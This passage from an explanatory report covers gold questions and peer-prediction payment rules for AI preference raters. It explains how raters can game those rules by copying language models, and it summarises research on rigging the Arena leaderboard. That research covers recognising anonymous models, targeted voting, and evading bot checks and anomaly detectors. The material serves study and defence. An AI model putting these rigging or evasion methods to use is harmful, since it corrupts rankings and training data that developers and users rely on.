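The two criteria conflict because ordinary comparisons are often close, so pairs with obvious winners are not typical. Raters may be able to judge an obvious pair at a glance, so passing such questions does not show that they take care over difficult ones. The selection method also favours questions that a machine answers correctly, so raters who copy a chatbot's choices will probably pass.

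### The experiment on preference data

Liu and colleagues compared attention checks with gold questions on 90 Prolific workers. Each worker saw nine pairs of answers to questions about risky or harmful subjects and chose the safer answer in each pair. Two of the nine pairs were checks, and workers who got both right received a bonus worth half their base pay. For 45 workers, the checks were gold questions. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer. In one pair, the instruction was to select the less safe answer, so a worker who judged safety carefully but overlooked the instruction would fail.

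The researchers then measured accuracy on the other seven pairs:

| Type of check | Accuracy of workers who passed | Accuracy of workers who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Real gold questions separated good workers from poor ones more clearly, as the theory predicts, but the 4.1-point advantage could easily be due to chance. With seven questions per worker and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of that difference is nearly five points if half the workers in each group passed, and larger if the split was uneven.

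The experiment shows how well the checks sorted workers, but not whether the checks made anyone try harder, which would require a comparison group with no checks or no bonus. The seven ordinary pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed to score them. The results may therefore not hold for comparisons that depend on style or taste.

### When a wrong answer is an honest one

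Liu and colleagues recognise that people can legitimately prefer different answers, so they want gold questions to have answers that are certain. They consider some pairs unsuitable, such as two similar accounts of the history of the bed. Avoiding evenly split pairs reduces legitimate disagreement but does not remove it, because a reward model's confidence reflects how people chose in its training data. If 95% of people prefer one answer, the model can have high confidence in that answer even though the other 5% may be sincere.

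The harm depends on whether the same people keep disagreeing with the expected answers. Suppose a requester uses 20 gold questions, and 95% of attentive raters choose the expected answer to each. If the disagreements are scattered at random, an attentive rater gets 19 right on average and has a more than 99% chance of reaching a pass mark of 16. Now suppose everyone agrees on ten of the questions, but the other ten concern jokes about religion and the same 5% of raters dissent on all of them. Those raters get exactly ten right, the average score of someone clicking at random, and lose the bonus.

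Raters with minority preferences could keep a bonus tied to gold questions by giving the answers they expect the majority to give. The bonus then rewards strategic misreporting. Disguising the gold questions well makes this worse, because raters who cannot tell them from ordinary questions have to imitate the majority on both. The requester might lose the minority's preferences without excluding anyone, and the data would look better because agreement would rise.

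A requester can limit the damage by using gold questions only where the written instructions or the facts settle the answer. In the safety experiment, for example, workers had to choose the answer less likely to cause harm, even if they liked the other one better. Such questions can show whether a rater reads carefully, but they don't directly test judgements of humour or tone.

Another option is to show a rater the same pair twice, with the order reversed, and check whether the choice stays the same. This does not penalise a consistent minority view, and it exposes someone who always picks the answer on the left. But honest raters sometimes change their minds when two answers are close in quality, and someone who clicks at random will match their earlier choice half the time. A rater who consistently votes for a favoured product, or copies a chatbot that gives stable answers, will pass.

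## Theory of paying for honest answers without an answer key

A requester cannot write a gold question about which of two jokes is funnier, but can compare raters' answers with one another. Peer prediction bases pay on this comparison. Its designers have proved that careful, honest work earns the most under several payment rules, but most of the proofs assume that raters can reach matching answers only by doing the work. That assumption fails when raters get their answers from the same language model.

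### Why paying for agreement fails

The simplest rule pays a rater $1 for each answer that matches another rater's. Honest raters who agree on 70% of comparisons earn 70 cents per comparison on average. If all raters instead choose the answer on the left every time, each earns $1 per comparison without reading anything.

Paying raters for matching answers can also punish honesty when nobody coordinates. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, give the example of a set of messages of which only 5% are toxic. Suppose careful raters classify each message correctly 90% of the time. Two of them agree on 82% of messages, but someone who always answers "not toxic" matches a careful rater on 86%. Even a rater who finds a message toxic is more likely to be paid for answering "not toxic", because the next careful rater has a 64% chance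 of giving that answer.

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the peer-prediction method as a remedy in 2005. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, describe it as a way to reward reports that predict other raters' reports. In the toxicity example, a careful rater who finds a message toxic should expect a 36% chance that the next rater will call it toxic too. A careful rater who finds it harmless should expect only a 10% chance. The requester calculates these figures in advance and treats each report as the corresponding forecast, q. One possible payment is 1 − (q − x)², where x is 1 if the next rater says "toxic" and 0 otherwise. A rater who finds a message toxic then expects 0.77 for saying so and 0.71 for calling it harmless.

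This works only if the requester knows the probabilities beforehand, and raters can still earn more by all ignoring the task. If everyone always says "not toxic", each earns 0.99, compared with an average of 0.89 for honest work, and nobody gains by being the only one to change. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that every such rule has this flaw when two raters report only their own answers to a single two-option question.

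Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, does not require advance knowledge from the requester. Each rater gives an answer and a forecast of how everyone else will answer. But its guarantee requires many raters per question, which makes it expensive. Shnayder and colleagues also consider such schemes hard to use in practice, because the forecasts need a cumbersome interface and people reason badly about probabilities.

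### Subtracting chance agreement

Dasgupta and Ghosh solved the problem of blind agreement by using several tasks. Suppose Ana judges pairs 1 and 2, and Ben judges pairs 1 and 3. The requester pays each of them 1 if their choices match on pair 1, and subtracts 1 if Ana's choice on pair 2 matches Ben's on pair 3. Neither knows which pair serves which purpose. If both always choose the left answer, each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Random choices also earn zero on average, even if they favour one side, because they match as often on different pairs as on the same one. Ana and Ben profit only if something about the shared pair makes them agree more often than they would on different pairs.

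In the toxicity example, honest raters agree on 82% of shared messages, and their answers on different messages would match about 76% of the time by chance, so they earn the difference, 0.06 per message. If half of the messages were toxic, they would earn 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. Careful work therefore earns little when nearly all the answers are the same. Comparisons avoid this problem if the requester shuffles which response appears on the left.

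Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting form an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to deviate. They also prove that no other equilibrium pays more. If each task has even a small chance of going to a trusted rater who is right more than half the time, honest work becomes essentially the only equilibrium. Their model assumes that every task has a correct answer that nobody can observe, and that raters do not know whom the requester will compare them with. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that the result also requires tasks with two possible answers and raters whose answers are positively correlated.

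### Rating scales and correlated agreement

Many preference interfaces offer more than two options. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", when one rater chooses the first point, other raters are more likely to choose the first or second. If payment depends only on exact matches, raters can earn more by agreeing to report "A much better" whenever they would otherwise choose either of those points, and the requester can no longer distinguish between the two.

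The correlated agreement mechanism, which Shnayder and colleagues introduced, removes this incentive. For each pair of possible answers i and j, the requester calculates

$$\Delta_{ij} = P(i,j) - P(i)\,P(j)$$

Here P(i,j) is the probability that two honest raters give answers i and j to the same question, and P(i)P(j) is the probability that they give those answers to two different questions. The requester counts i and j as a match if Δ is positive, even if they differ. Pay is still matches on a shared question minus matches across different questions. With two options and positively correlated raters, this is the same rule as before.

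Someone who always gives the same answer earns zero on average, because every row and column of Δ adds up to zero. Shnayder and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies pays more than honesty and that anyone who answers without looking earns strictly less. They call this property informed truthfulness. Other strategies that use what a rater has seen can still pay as much as honesty. For instance, if "A much better" and "A slightly better" match the same set of answers, a rater loses nothing by reporting the first in place of the second.

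Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 marks that students on 17 online courses gave one another on 104 questions. The condition that makes exact matching safe held for about a third of the questions with three options and for none with more. In roughly half of the cases, correlated agreement ruled out ties between honest answers and other strategies, apart from some coordinated relabelling of the answers.

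A requester who does not know which answers tend to occur together can estimate this from the raters' reports. To prevent raters from influencing their own scoring, the requester splits the tasks into two halves and scores each half using the estimate from the other. This works well only with many tasks, and the number required rises steeply with the number of answer options.

### A payment rule for comparisons

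The rules above assume that all questions look alike before anyone reads them and that the answer to one reveals nothing about another. Comparisons among several answers to the same prompt violate this assumption. If most people prefer A to B and B to C, most will probably prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) use this relationship to set payments.

Suppose Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. Let s be 1 if a rater prefers the first answer named and −1 if they prefer the second. Ana's bonus-penalty payment is

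$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Carla}}$$

If Ana chooses A, she gains 2 when Carla prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to B, since together their choices rank A above B. She loses 2 when their choices rank B above C and C above A, and otherwise gets nothing. Her own preference for A suggests that A is good or B is poor, so she should expect to gain more often than she loses.

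The proof relies on strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most choices favour A over C and most favour C over B, the share favouring A over B must exceed both majorities. The Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models use, has this property. If A's reward is 1 higher than C's and C's is 1 higher than B's, A beats C 73% of the time, C beats B 73% of the time, and A beats B 88% of the time.

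Chen and colleagues prove that their rule is "symmetrically strongly truthful", which means that honest reporting is an equilibrium and pays more than any other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy, except that it pays the same if everyone reports the opposite of what they think. The guarantee does not cover equilibria in which raters use different strategies. Some of these might pay more, but Chen and colleagues think they would take too much coordination to arise naturally.

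The proof also assumes that raters have no reason to expect in advance that one answer will be more popular. If Ana knew the rewards in the Bradley–Terry example, she could earn 0.92 on average by always choosing A, but only 0.70 by answering honestly, because she would sometimes prefer B. Similarly, a rater who knows that most people like flattering answers has a reason to choose a flattering answer even when she dislikes it.

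Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 249 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi. For each person, they repeatedly drew three kinds of sushi and two other people, then averaged 100 payments. More than 75% of people had a positive average payment with the real rankings, compared with about half when the researchers replaced everyone's choices with random ones. A person who answered at random while the others were honest also tended to earn less. To limit violations of transitivity, the main test used women aged 30 to 49, mostly raised in the same part of Japan, who had spent more than five minutes on the task. Another test with looser selection criteria also favoured the rule.

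The second dataset covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm and was used to test a related rule for social networks, which rewards people for agreeing with a friend and penalises them for agreeing with someone who is not a friend. When the question was whether they listened to Lady Gaga, honest answers earned 0.37 on average and random ones almost nothing. This rule is less relevant to preference data, since a developer rarely knows which raters are friends.

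Both tests calculated what existing answers would have earned, so they did not measure whether the prospect of payment makes people more honest. The comparison rule also needs at least three answers to each prompt, but chatbots and open voting sites usually show two. Chen and colleagues calculate that adding the necessary comparisons to an existing plan could make the plan up to six times larger.

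### Raters who share a language model

Suppose each side has the better answer half the time, so that two raters' choices on different pairs match half the time. If two honest raters agree on 70% of shared pairs, they score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Two raters who copy the same language model always agree on shared pairs, so they score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

Copying a language model pays even when the other rater is honest. If the model matches an honest rater on 70% of pairs, the copier scores 0.2, the same as an honest rater but with less work. In this example, copying never earns less than honesty and earns much more when others copy too. Even without a language model, raters who always choose the longer answer agree perfectly on shared pairs and only by chance on different ones.

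Chen and colleagues' comparison rule has the same weakness. If raters copy a model that ranks all the answers consistently, they earn an average of 0.67 per comparison when the requester draws answers at random. Honest raters who each follow a common ranking 80% of the time, with independent errors, earn 0.24.

Theorists recognised the danger of low-effort signals before chatbots were common. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) recommends spot checks instead of peer prediction. A trusted judge evaluates a random sample of tasks, and other raters' answers do not affect pay. The paper proves that, under natural conditions, adding peer prediction to spot checks never reduces the number of checks needed and can increase it. In the example above, two copiers earn 0.3 more than honest raters, so the checks would first have to offset that difference. Dasgupta and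 Ghosh had earlier rejected random checks as wasteful at the scale required. For matters of taste, spot checks have the same problem as gold questions, because the trusted judge's preference is only one more opinion.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls low-effort signals a potentially very strong objection to peer prediction and describes another remedy by Kong and Schoenebeck. Their rule pays careful raters for correctly predicting the low-effort answers of less careful ones. It assumes that anyone who does the work also has the information that a careless rater uses. But a person who has read two poems carefully may not know which one a chatbot would choose.

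### Using the requester's own model

Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest that the requester also collect the low-effort answers by having a language model judge the same pairs. The requester then divides the pairs into two groups, according to whether the model chose the left or right answer. Pay is again agreement on a shared pair minus agreement across different pairs, but the different pairs must now come from the same group.

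Copiers whose answers match the requester's model give the same answer to every pair in a group. They agree 100% of the time on both shared and different pairs, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters who choose the model's answer 70% of the time agree on different pairs in the same group with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If they agree on 70% of shared pairs, they score 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12.

| Raters compared | Standard score | Score within the model's groups |
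|---|---|---|
| Two honest raters | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.58 = 0.12 |
| Two copiers | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| One of each | 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 |

For two options, the expected score is

$$S = \sum_z P(Z=z)\Big[P(X_i=X_j \mid Z=z) - \sum_x P(X_i=x \mid Z=z)\,P(X_j=x \mid Z=z)\Big]$$

where Z is the model's answer, and X<sub>i</sub> and X<sub>j</sub> are the two raters' answers. The score measures how much one rater's answer reveals about the other's when the requester already knows the model's. With more options, the requester works out which answers count as matches separately for each value of Z.

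Copiers score zero only if the requester's labels account for all of their agreement. Suppose they share a single set of answers that matches the requester's labels on 90% of pairs. They agree on every shared pair, but only 82% of the time when their answers to different pairs in the same group are compared. They score the difference, 0.18, and earn more than honest raters. Honest raters earn more only if the match exceeds about 94%. If each copier instead queries the model separately, and their departures from the requester's labels are independent, they agree 82% of the time on both shared and different pairs and score zero.

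Deliberate colluders can also choose a source that the requester does not know about, such as a rule that decides each pair by the first letter of the prompt. If this rule is unrelated to the answers' quality or the model's choices, two colluders score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 even under the new scheme. A colluder and an honest rater each score zero when paired. With honest pairs scoring 0.12, colluders earn more than honest raters once they make up about 19% of the workforce. Zhang, Pang and colleagues designed the method to catch people who copy known models, and it offers no general protection against sybil attacks.

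### What the method can and cannot catch

The guarantee is stronger when the requester's model reproduces the low-effort answers more closely. If the model's labels account for nearly all the agreement among copiers, and nearly all the connection between their answers and the truth, no strategy based on the low-effort answers can earn noticeably more than honesty. Zhang, Pang and colleagues also prove a guarantee under a weaker condition. After accounting for the requester's labels, honest raters' answers must be more closely related to one another than a copier's answers are to an honest rater's or to another copier's.

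The weaker condition covers only what Zhang, Pang and colleagues call naive strategies. A naive cheat answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest, without letting their own judgement decide which to copy. A more sophisticated cheat could form an opinion on every question and then combine it with the model's answer, for example by reporting "yes" if either says "yes". Zhang, Pang and colleagues prove that if copiers' answers remain related after accounting for the requester's labels, such a combination can sometimes earn more than honesty. They consider this unrealistic for people who want to save effort, because it requires doing the work first.

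They tested these conditions on two datasets of subjective judgements. In the first, Mechanical Turk workers had labelled 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, with five workers per comment. The second contained 10,461 pairwise comparisons of chatbot answers, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts from Prolific on a five-point scale that included ties. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered every question three times, so that separate runs could represent two copiers and the requester.

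The stronger condition generally failed. Even when the copier and the requester used the same model, the copier's answers were still somewhat related to people's answers. The weaker condition generally held when both used the same model, but the requester's labels were often much less useful when they came from a different one. In one dataset, GPT-4's answers were initially more closely related to human answers than two experts' answers were to each other, but this reversed once the researchers accounted for a separate run of GPT-4.

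To test detection, the researchers treated all the original workers as honest and replaced some of them with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of workers copied GPT-4, up to 20% guessed at random, and up to 20% gave the most common answer on nine questions in ten. The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheat, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing:

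| Scoring method | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Agreement that differs from the model | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Dawid and Skene's method | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Correlated agreement | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Correlated agreement within the model's groups | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.85 |

The new method improved little on correlated agreement for the social media comments but considerably for the preference data. Its advantage on the preference data was even larger in the worst tenth of the simulated mixtures, where it scored 0.77 or less while the other methods scored 0.45 or less and so tended to rank cheats above the original workers. Dawid and Skene's method often did better when there were no copiers, and older methods also work well when copiers are few or use different models.

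A method that scores 0.85 still makes many mistakes. If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 5% of honest workers would catch about 43% of cheats. Among 1,000 workers, 100 of them cheats, it would flag about 43 cheats and 45 honest people. However, some of the original workers may also have cheated, which would make the method look worse than it is.

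The requester may not need to run the model on every pair. Having it label half the pairs was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement in all but one of the tested combinations of dataset and model. A requester who doesn't know which model the cheats use can calculate a score for each likely model and keep the lowest. The five models in these tests were already old by late 2026, and newer ones may resemble human raters more closely. Zhang, Pang and colleagues warn that if models become much better than people at a task, the method could reward the wrong kind of agreement.

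### Noisy pay and risk-averse raters

Individual payments are −1, 0 or 1, so they vary widely around the average score of 0.12. If the score for each pair uses a separate set of comparisons, an honest rater has about a 37% chance of totalling zero or less after ten pairs and about a 4% chance after 100.

Avoiding negative payments is expensive. Suppose careful judgement costs a rater 30 cents more in effort than copying. If honest raters score 0.12 higher than copiers on average, the requester has to pay at least $2.50 per point to cover that effort (0.12 × $2.50 = $0.30). A rater could then lose $2.50 on a single judgement, so the requester has to add a flat $2.50 to prevent losses. Honest raters would earn $2.80 per judgement on average, and copiers $2.50.

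A requester could save money by paying a fixed bonus only to raters whose total score exceeds a threshold. But the usual proofs show that honesty gives the highest average score, and the strategy with the highest average is not always the most likely to pass a threshold. Risk aversion causes a similar problem. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, describe a case in which two raters answer two questions, each of which serves once as the shared question and once for comparison. A rater who gives the same answer to both questions always scores zero, while an honest rater can score from −1 to 1. The honest rater earns more on average, but a cautious person may prefer the certain zero.

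Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore look for rules under which honesty gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as dishonesty does. Anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one then has a reason to be honest, whatever their attitude to risk. One simple way is to turn the score into the chance of winning a fixed prize, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had already suggested for risk-averse people. However, a lottery adds noise. On a scale from −1 to 1, an average score of 0.12 becomes a 56% chance of winning, compared with 50% for a copier. Splitting the questions into groups, each with its own smaller lottery, reduces the noise but does not eliminate it.

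Their new rule, enforced agreement, avoids the lottery when there are two options. The requester decides in advance how many "left" answers each rater should have, for example 50 out of 100. If someone gives 60, the requester changes ten of them at random for scoring and pays for simple agreement. If a rater always answers "left", the requester changes half of those answers, so the rater gains nothing from the repetition. In simulations with 50 raters and 500 tasks, based on patterns in real labels, this rule with a threshold bonus was the cheapest way to obtain a given level of effort.

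Enforced agreement does not guard against raters who copy their answers from the same model. If the model chooses "left" half the time, two raters who copy it need no corrections and agree on every answer, so they score 1 while honest raters score 0.7.

### Minority tastes and practical use

Peer prediction can penalise sincere people whose tastes are unusual. Suppose pairs of answers differ only in length, and 70% of raters always prefer the longer answer while 30% always prefer the shorter one. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, the majority score 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and the minority score 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, which is worse than random clicking. As with gold questions, the minority would earn more by imitating the majority. Chen and colleagues recognise a similar problem and expect their rule to suit questions on which most people broadly agree, such as the quality of chatbot answers, better than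 politics or other polarised subjects.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues' method removes this penalty if the requester's model always prefers the longer answer, because each rater then gives the same response throughout a group and scores zero. But the majority also lose their reward for honest work, and the minority would still lose money on any difference in taste that the model does not reflect.

Raters' impressions are also more finely graded than the answers they can give. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) studies raters who form an impression anywhere on a continuous scale but must report "high" or "low". Payment can encourage them to shift their threshold between the two. A preference rater who slightly favours the left-hand answer might therefore choose the right-hand one if that seemed more likely to pay.

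Explaining the rule to raters could be difficult. Their pay depends on strangers' answers, including answers to different questions, and raters who are told only that they earn more for agreeing may guess the majority view. The requester could promise that honesty pays best, but raters would have no easy way to check this. Experiments with people are inconclusive. Shnayder and colleagues cite one study in which the temptation to coordinate on uninformative answers mattered and another in which it did not seem to. The second offered many possible answers, which made coordination harder.

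These payment rules only work when several raters judge the same or linked pairs, which chatbot users rarely do. Like bonuses tied to gold questions, they also do little to deter someone who wants to change the model's behaviour.

The support for these rules comes from proofs, simulations and existing datasets, not from AI developers' payment records. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether any developer uses peer prediction to set pay.

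## Simulated attacks on open voting sites

Visitors to the voting site Arena are unpaid, so the site cannot use payment rules to deter dishonest voting and has to protect its rankings in other ways. Researchers have tested how vulnerable the rankings are by adding false votes to offline copies of the site's records. Many of these simulated attacks succeeded, but in most of them the researchers assumed that the site would count every false vote.

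### From votes to ratings

Visitors to Arena write their own prompts, and the site hides the names of the two competing models until they have voted. This makes it harder to vote for a favourite.

At first the site adjusted the two models' ratings after each vote, much as chess federations do after a game. According to *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025), it later switched to calculating all the ratings at once with the Bradley–Terry formula, which reward models also use. On the site's scale, which comes from chess, a 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time. The site counts a tie as one win for each side. It lists a public model once its rating has stabilised, which takes at least 1,000 votes according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

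### Why anyone would rig the ranking

Developers advertise their positions on the leaderboard. When Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, presented Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025, he announced that it led every ranking on the site, according to ZDNet Korea's *AI 평가의 역설...기술 발전 아닌 '관심 끌기' 경쟁으로 변질됐다*. The site began as a university project, became a company in April 2025 and was valued at $600 million a month later. Gamblers also have a motive to manipulate the rankings. Mousterou pointed out in January 2025 that Polymarket, a betting site, was using the leaderboard to settle bets on which company had the top model.

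The votes also serve as preference data. Arena has released samples of its records, which contain the prompt, both answers, the models' names and the visitor's choice. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) used the largest release then available, about 55,000 votes. They note that data from open platforms have helped researchers train and test reward models. A false vote in a published dataset can reach a reward model even if the site later removes it from the ranking.

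### Voting for one model

To favour a particular model, an attacker has to know which anonymous answer came from that model. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that hiding the models' names offers little protection. They tested 22 models and could recognise a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy in most cases. They told the site's developers about the problem in August 2024, and several of them became co-authors.

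The team then simulated an attack on a copy of 1.67 million real votes. The simulated attacker voted whenever it recognised the target model and otherwise left without voting. The number of votes needed depended on the model and the size of the move:

| Change in the target's rank | Votes | Prompts submitted |
|---|---|---|
| From 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| From 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| From 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
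| From 3rd down to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| From 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The summary figure of roughly a thousand votes is about right for a small move near the top. But the attacker also has to submit about 65 prompts for each useful vote, because the site picks the models and the target seldom appears. The site might notice that many prompts.

A real attacker would probably cast more votes than the table shows. The simulation assumed the attacker would mistake other models for the target 5% of the time. In 1,000 battles, the target would appear about 15 times, and the attacker would wrongly think it had appeared about 50 times. The published counts match only the battles that included the target. The mistaken votes would help many models and largely cancel out, but they would still use up the attacker's accounts.

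A change in rank can also reflect a very small change in rating. The model that moved from second to first already had 20,071 votes. If it had won 60% of them against similar opponents, another 696 wins would raise its rating by about 10 points. Its expected win rate against a previously equal opponent would then rise from 50% to 51.4%.

A few votes can change a close ranking even without an attacker. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed which version of GPT-4 came first by removing two of 57,477 votes. The researchers searched for votes whose removal would change the leader, so the result shows how close the top two models were and is not evidence of fraud.

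### Voting in every battle

With more than 190 models on the site, an attacker who waits for battles that include one target model can use only about 1% of them. Min and colleagues found a more efficient approach that works because the site calculates all the ratings together.

Suppose model T has split 100 votes evenly with model X, and X has split 100 votes evenly with model Y, so all three have the same rating. Someone then adds 20 votes for X over Y. X has now won 70 of their 120 battles and moves 58 points ahead of Y. T's record against X is still even, so T must have the same rating as X and also moves 58 points ahead of Y, even though none of the new votes involved T.

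Min and colleagues simulated attacks using about 1.7 million historical votes on 129 models. In each battle, the attacker cast whichever vote would most improve the target model's position. In one set of tests, 5,000 manipulated votes raised a model ranked 92nd by five places, while voting only in the target's own battles raised it by one place at most. With 20,000 votes, the target rose ten places, compared with at most five when the attacker voted only in its battles. The target rose by five or six places even when it never appeared in a manipulated battle. Up to 100,000 honest votes cast at the same time made little difference.

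Min and colleagues say that hundreds of votes can be enough to improve a ranking, but most of their published tests used thousands. A rise of five places for 5,000 votes is 1,000 votes per place, so hundreds would probably produce only a small rise. Their count includes every battle the attacker enters, so it should be compared with the number of prompts in Huang and colleagues' table, not the number of votes.

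Those tests assumed that the attacker could identify every model perfectly. In a more realistic test with an imperfect classifier, the target rose about five places on average if the attacker had the site's voting records and three if the attacker had only the public ratings. Voting only for the target raised it fewer than two places on average, even with perfect identification. This test covered just 25 models and about 23,000 votes, so each false vote had more influence than it would have had in the full record.

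### Careless and hostile voters

Most bad votes on an open site may come from people who have no wish to influence anything. Zhao and colleagues treated the 55,000 published votes as correct, then replaced some with random votes or with votes for a chosen model. They report the effect on three models:

| Model | Original rank | With 10% random votes | With 10% hostile votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 17 |
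| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 41 | 29 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 34 | 28 |

Hostile votes raised all three models. Random votes did not move models in a consistent direction. Llama-2-13b-chat, for example, fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%. This fits the earlier finding that random clicks shrink the gaps between answers without reversing a clear majority. Once the gaps are small, chance can decide the order. The three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data, or fewer than about 1,800 votes each on average. With so few votes, a rating has a standard error of at least eight points, which can easily exceed the gap between neighbouring models on a crowded leaderboard.

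Zhao and colleagues consider a ten per cent share of hostile votes feasible for a new model, because the site shows new models more often. For example, when they sent 100 automated prompts to the live site in October 2024, a fifth of the answers came from two related models that were released two days later. If each of those models took part in about a fifth of the battles, an attacker could collect 696 votes for one of them with roughly 3,500 prompts instead of 45,000.

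Careless and hostile voters are hard to tell apart because a surprising vote may come from random clicking, support for a favourite or a sincere preference for the less popular answer. Zhao and colleagues asked four computer science students to compare answers to open-ended questions, such as how to improve the education system. The students had clear criteria and unlimited time. Their agreement ranged from −12 to 27, depending on the models and the criterion, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement. A hostile voter can therefore hide by asking open-ended questions, because honest people also disagree about the answers.

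Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing people's overall rankings of models, since these tend to agree more closely than individual votes. A careless voter would have no stable ranking, while a hostile one would put the same model first too often. But the 1.67 million votes in Huang and colleagues' copy came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each. Three or four votes on different models give almost no information about a person's overall ranking, and an attacker with enough accounts can cast just as few votes from each.

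### Raising the price of a vote

Since a determined attacker could always hire people to vote, Huang and colleagues judge defences by how much they add to the cost of an attack. They express the cost as

$$C = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where N is the number of actions, m is the number each account can perform before the site stops it, and the last term is the one-time cost of learning to recognise the target. They put that last cost at no more than $440, which would be almost the whole bill on a site with no defences.

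Logins raise the price of an account, rate limits lower m, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, raise the price of each action. Suppose an account costs $1 and lasts for 100 prompts, and a service solves CAPTCHAs for one cent each. The 45,000 prompts needed to move from second to first would take 450 accounts and cost $1,340 in total, or $9,440 if accounts and CAPTCHAs cost ten times as much. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that such defences would deter pranksters and small-time gamblers more than a company with a model to promote.

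Each defence also affects honest visitors:

- A login costs most people nothing, because they already have an email address or a social media account. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. If they stop asking about private matters, the votes will no longer cover those questions.
- Rate limits mainly affect enthusiasts. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the median user's number of queries, which would restrict nearly half of its users.
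- Bot checks can delay people without stopping programs. In their October test, Zhao and colleagues got past both Cloudflare's bot protection and Google's reCAPTCHA with automated votes. They chose "tie" every time to limit any harm to the rankings. The test showed that the site accepted the submissions, but not that the votes survived later filtering.

A stricter rule would ignore or give less weight to prompts that someone had used before. Huang and colleagues estimate that recognising the target's answers would then cost an attacker about $2.20 per new prompt, or $99,000 for 45,000 prompts. But Min and colleagues found that their classifier still worked well enough on new prompts for the attack to succeed, so an attacker might avoid most of that expense. The rule would also discount honest visitors who asked a common question.

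Zhao and colleagues propose asking voters to explain their choices. This might make careless visitors think or abstain, but it would turn a quick vote into a writing task. A hostile voter could have a chatbot write the explanation.

### Looking for unusual voters

A site can also look for accounts whose votes differ from everyone else's. Huang and colleagues calculate the probability of an account's whole sequence of votes by multiplying together the probabilities that an ordinary user would make each choice. They flag the account if fewer than 1% of simulated ordinary users would produce a sequence at least as unlikely. Testing all 477,322 users in the dataset this way would flag up to about 4,800 of them even if every one were honest.

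The test caught attackers who supported the target and voted at random in other battles. It failed when they used the public leaderboard to vote like ordinary users in those battles. Huang and colleagues then tried publishing slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who voted according to them would stand out from people who read the answers. Larger alterations made attackers easier to catch but made the public leaderboard less accurate.

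Min and colleagues ran the same kind of test on their own attack. The test detected one version well, but when they mixed in about 20% normal votes, detection fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. The version that used only public ratings was hard to detect even without added normal votes.

They also tried filtering individual votes instead of voters, by discarding any vote for a model that was unlikely to win according to the existing ratings. Even when the filter removed every win by a model with less than a 30% chance, the attacks still raised the target by six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes. If 75% of people prefer one model to another, it removes the votes of the other 25% and makes the preference look unanimous. The two votes that decided first place in the MIT and IBM study were upsets of this kind, in which the leader lost to a model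 ranked 43rd or lower. An automated judge classified them as atypical, but there is no evidence that the people who cast them were dishonest.

### What has happened on the live site

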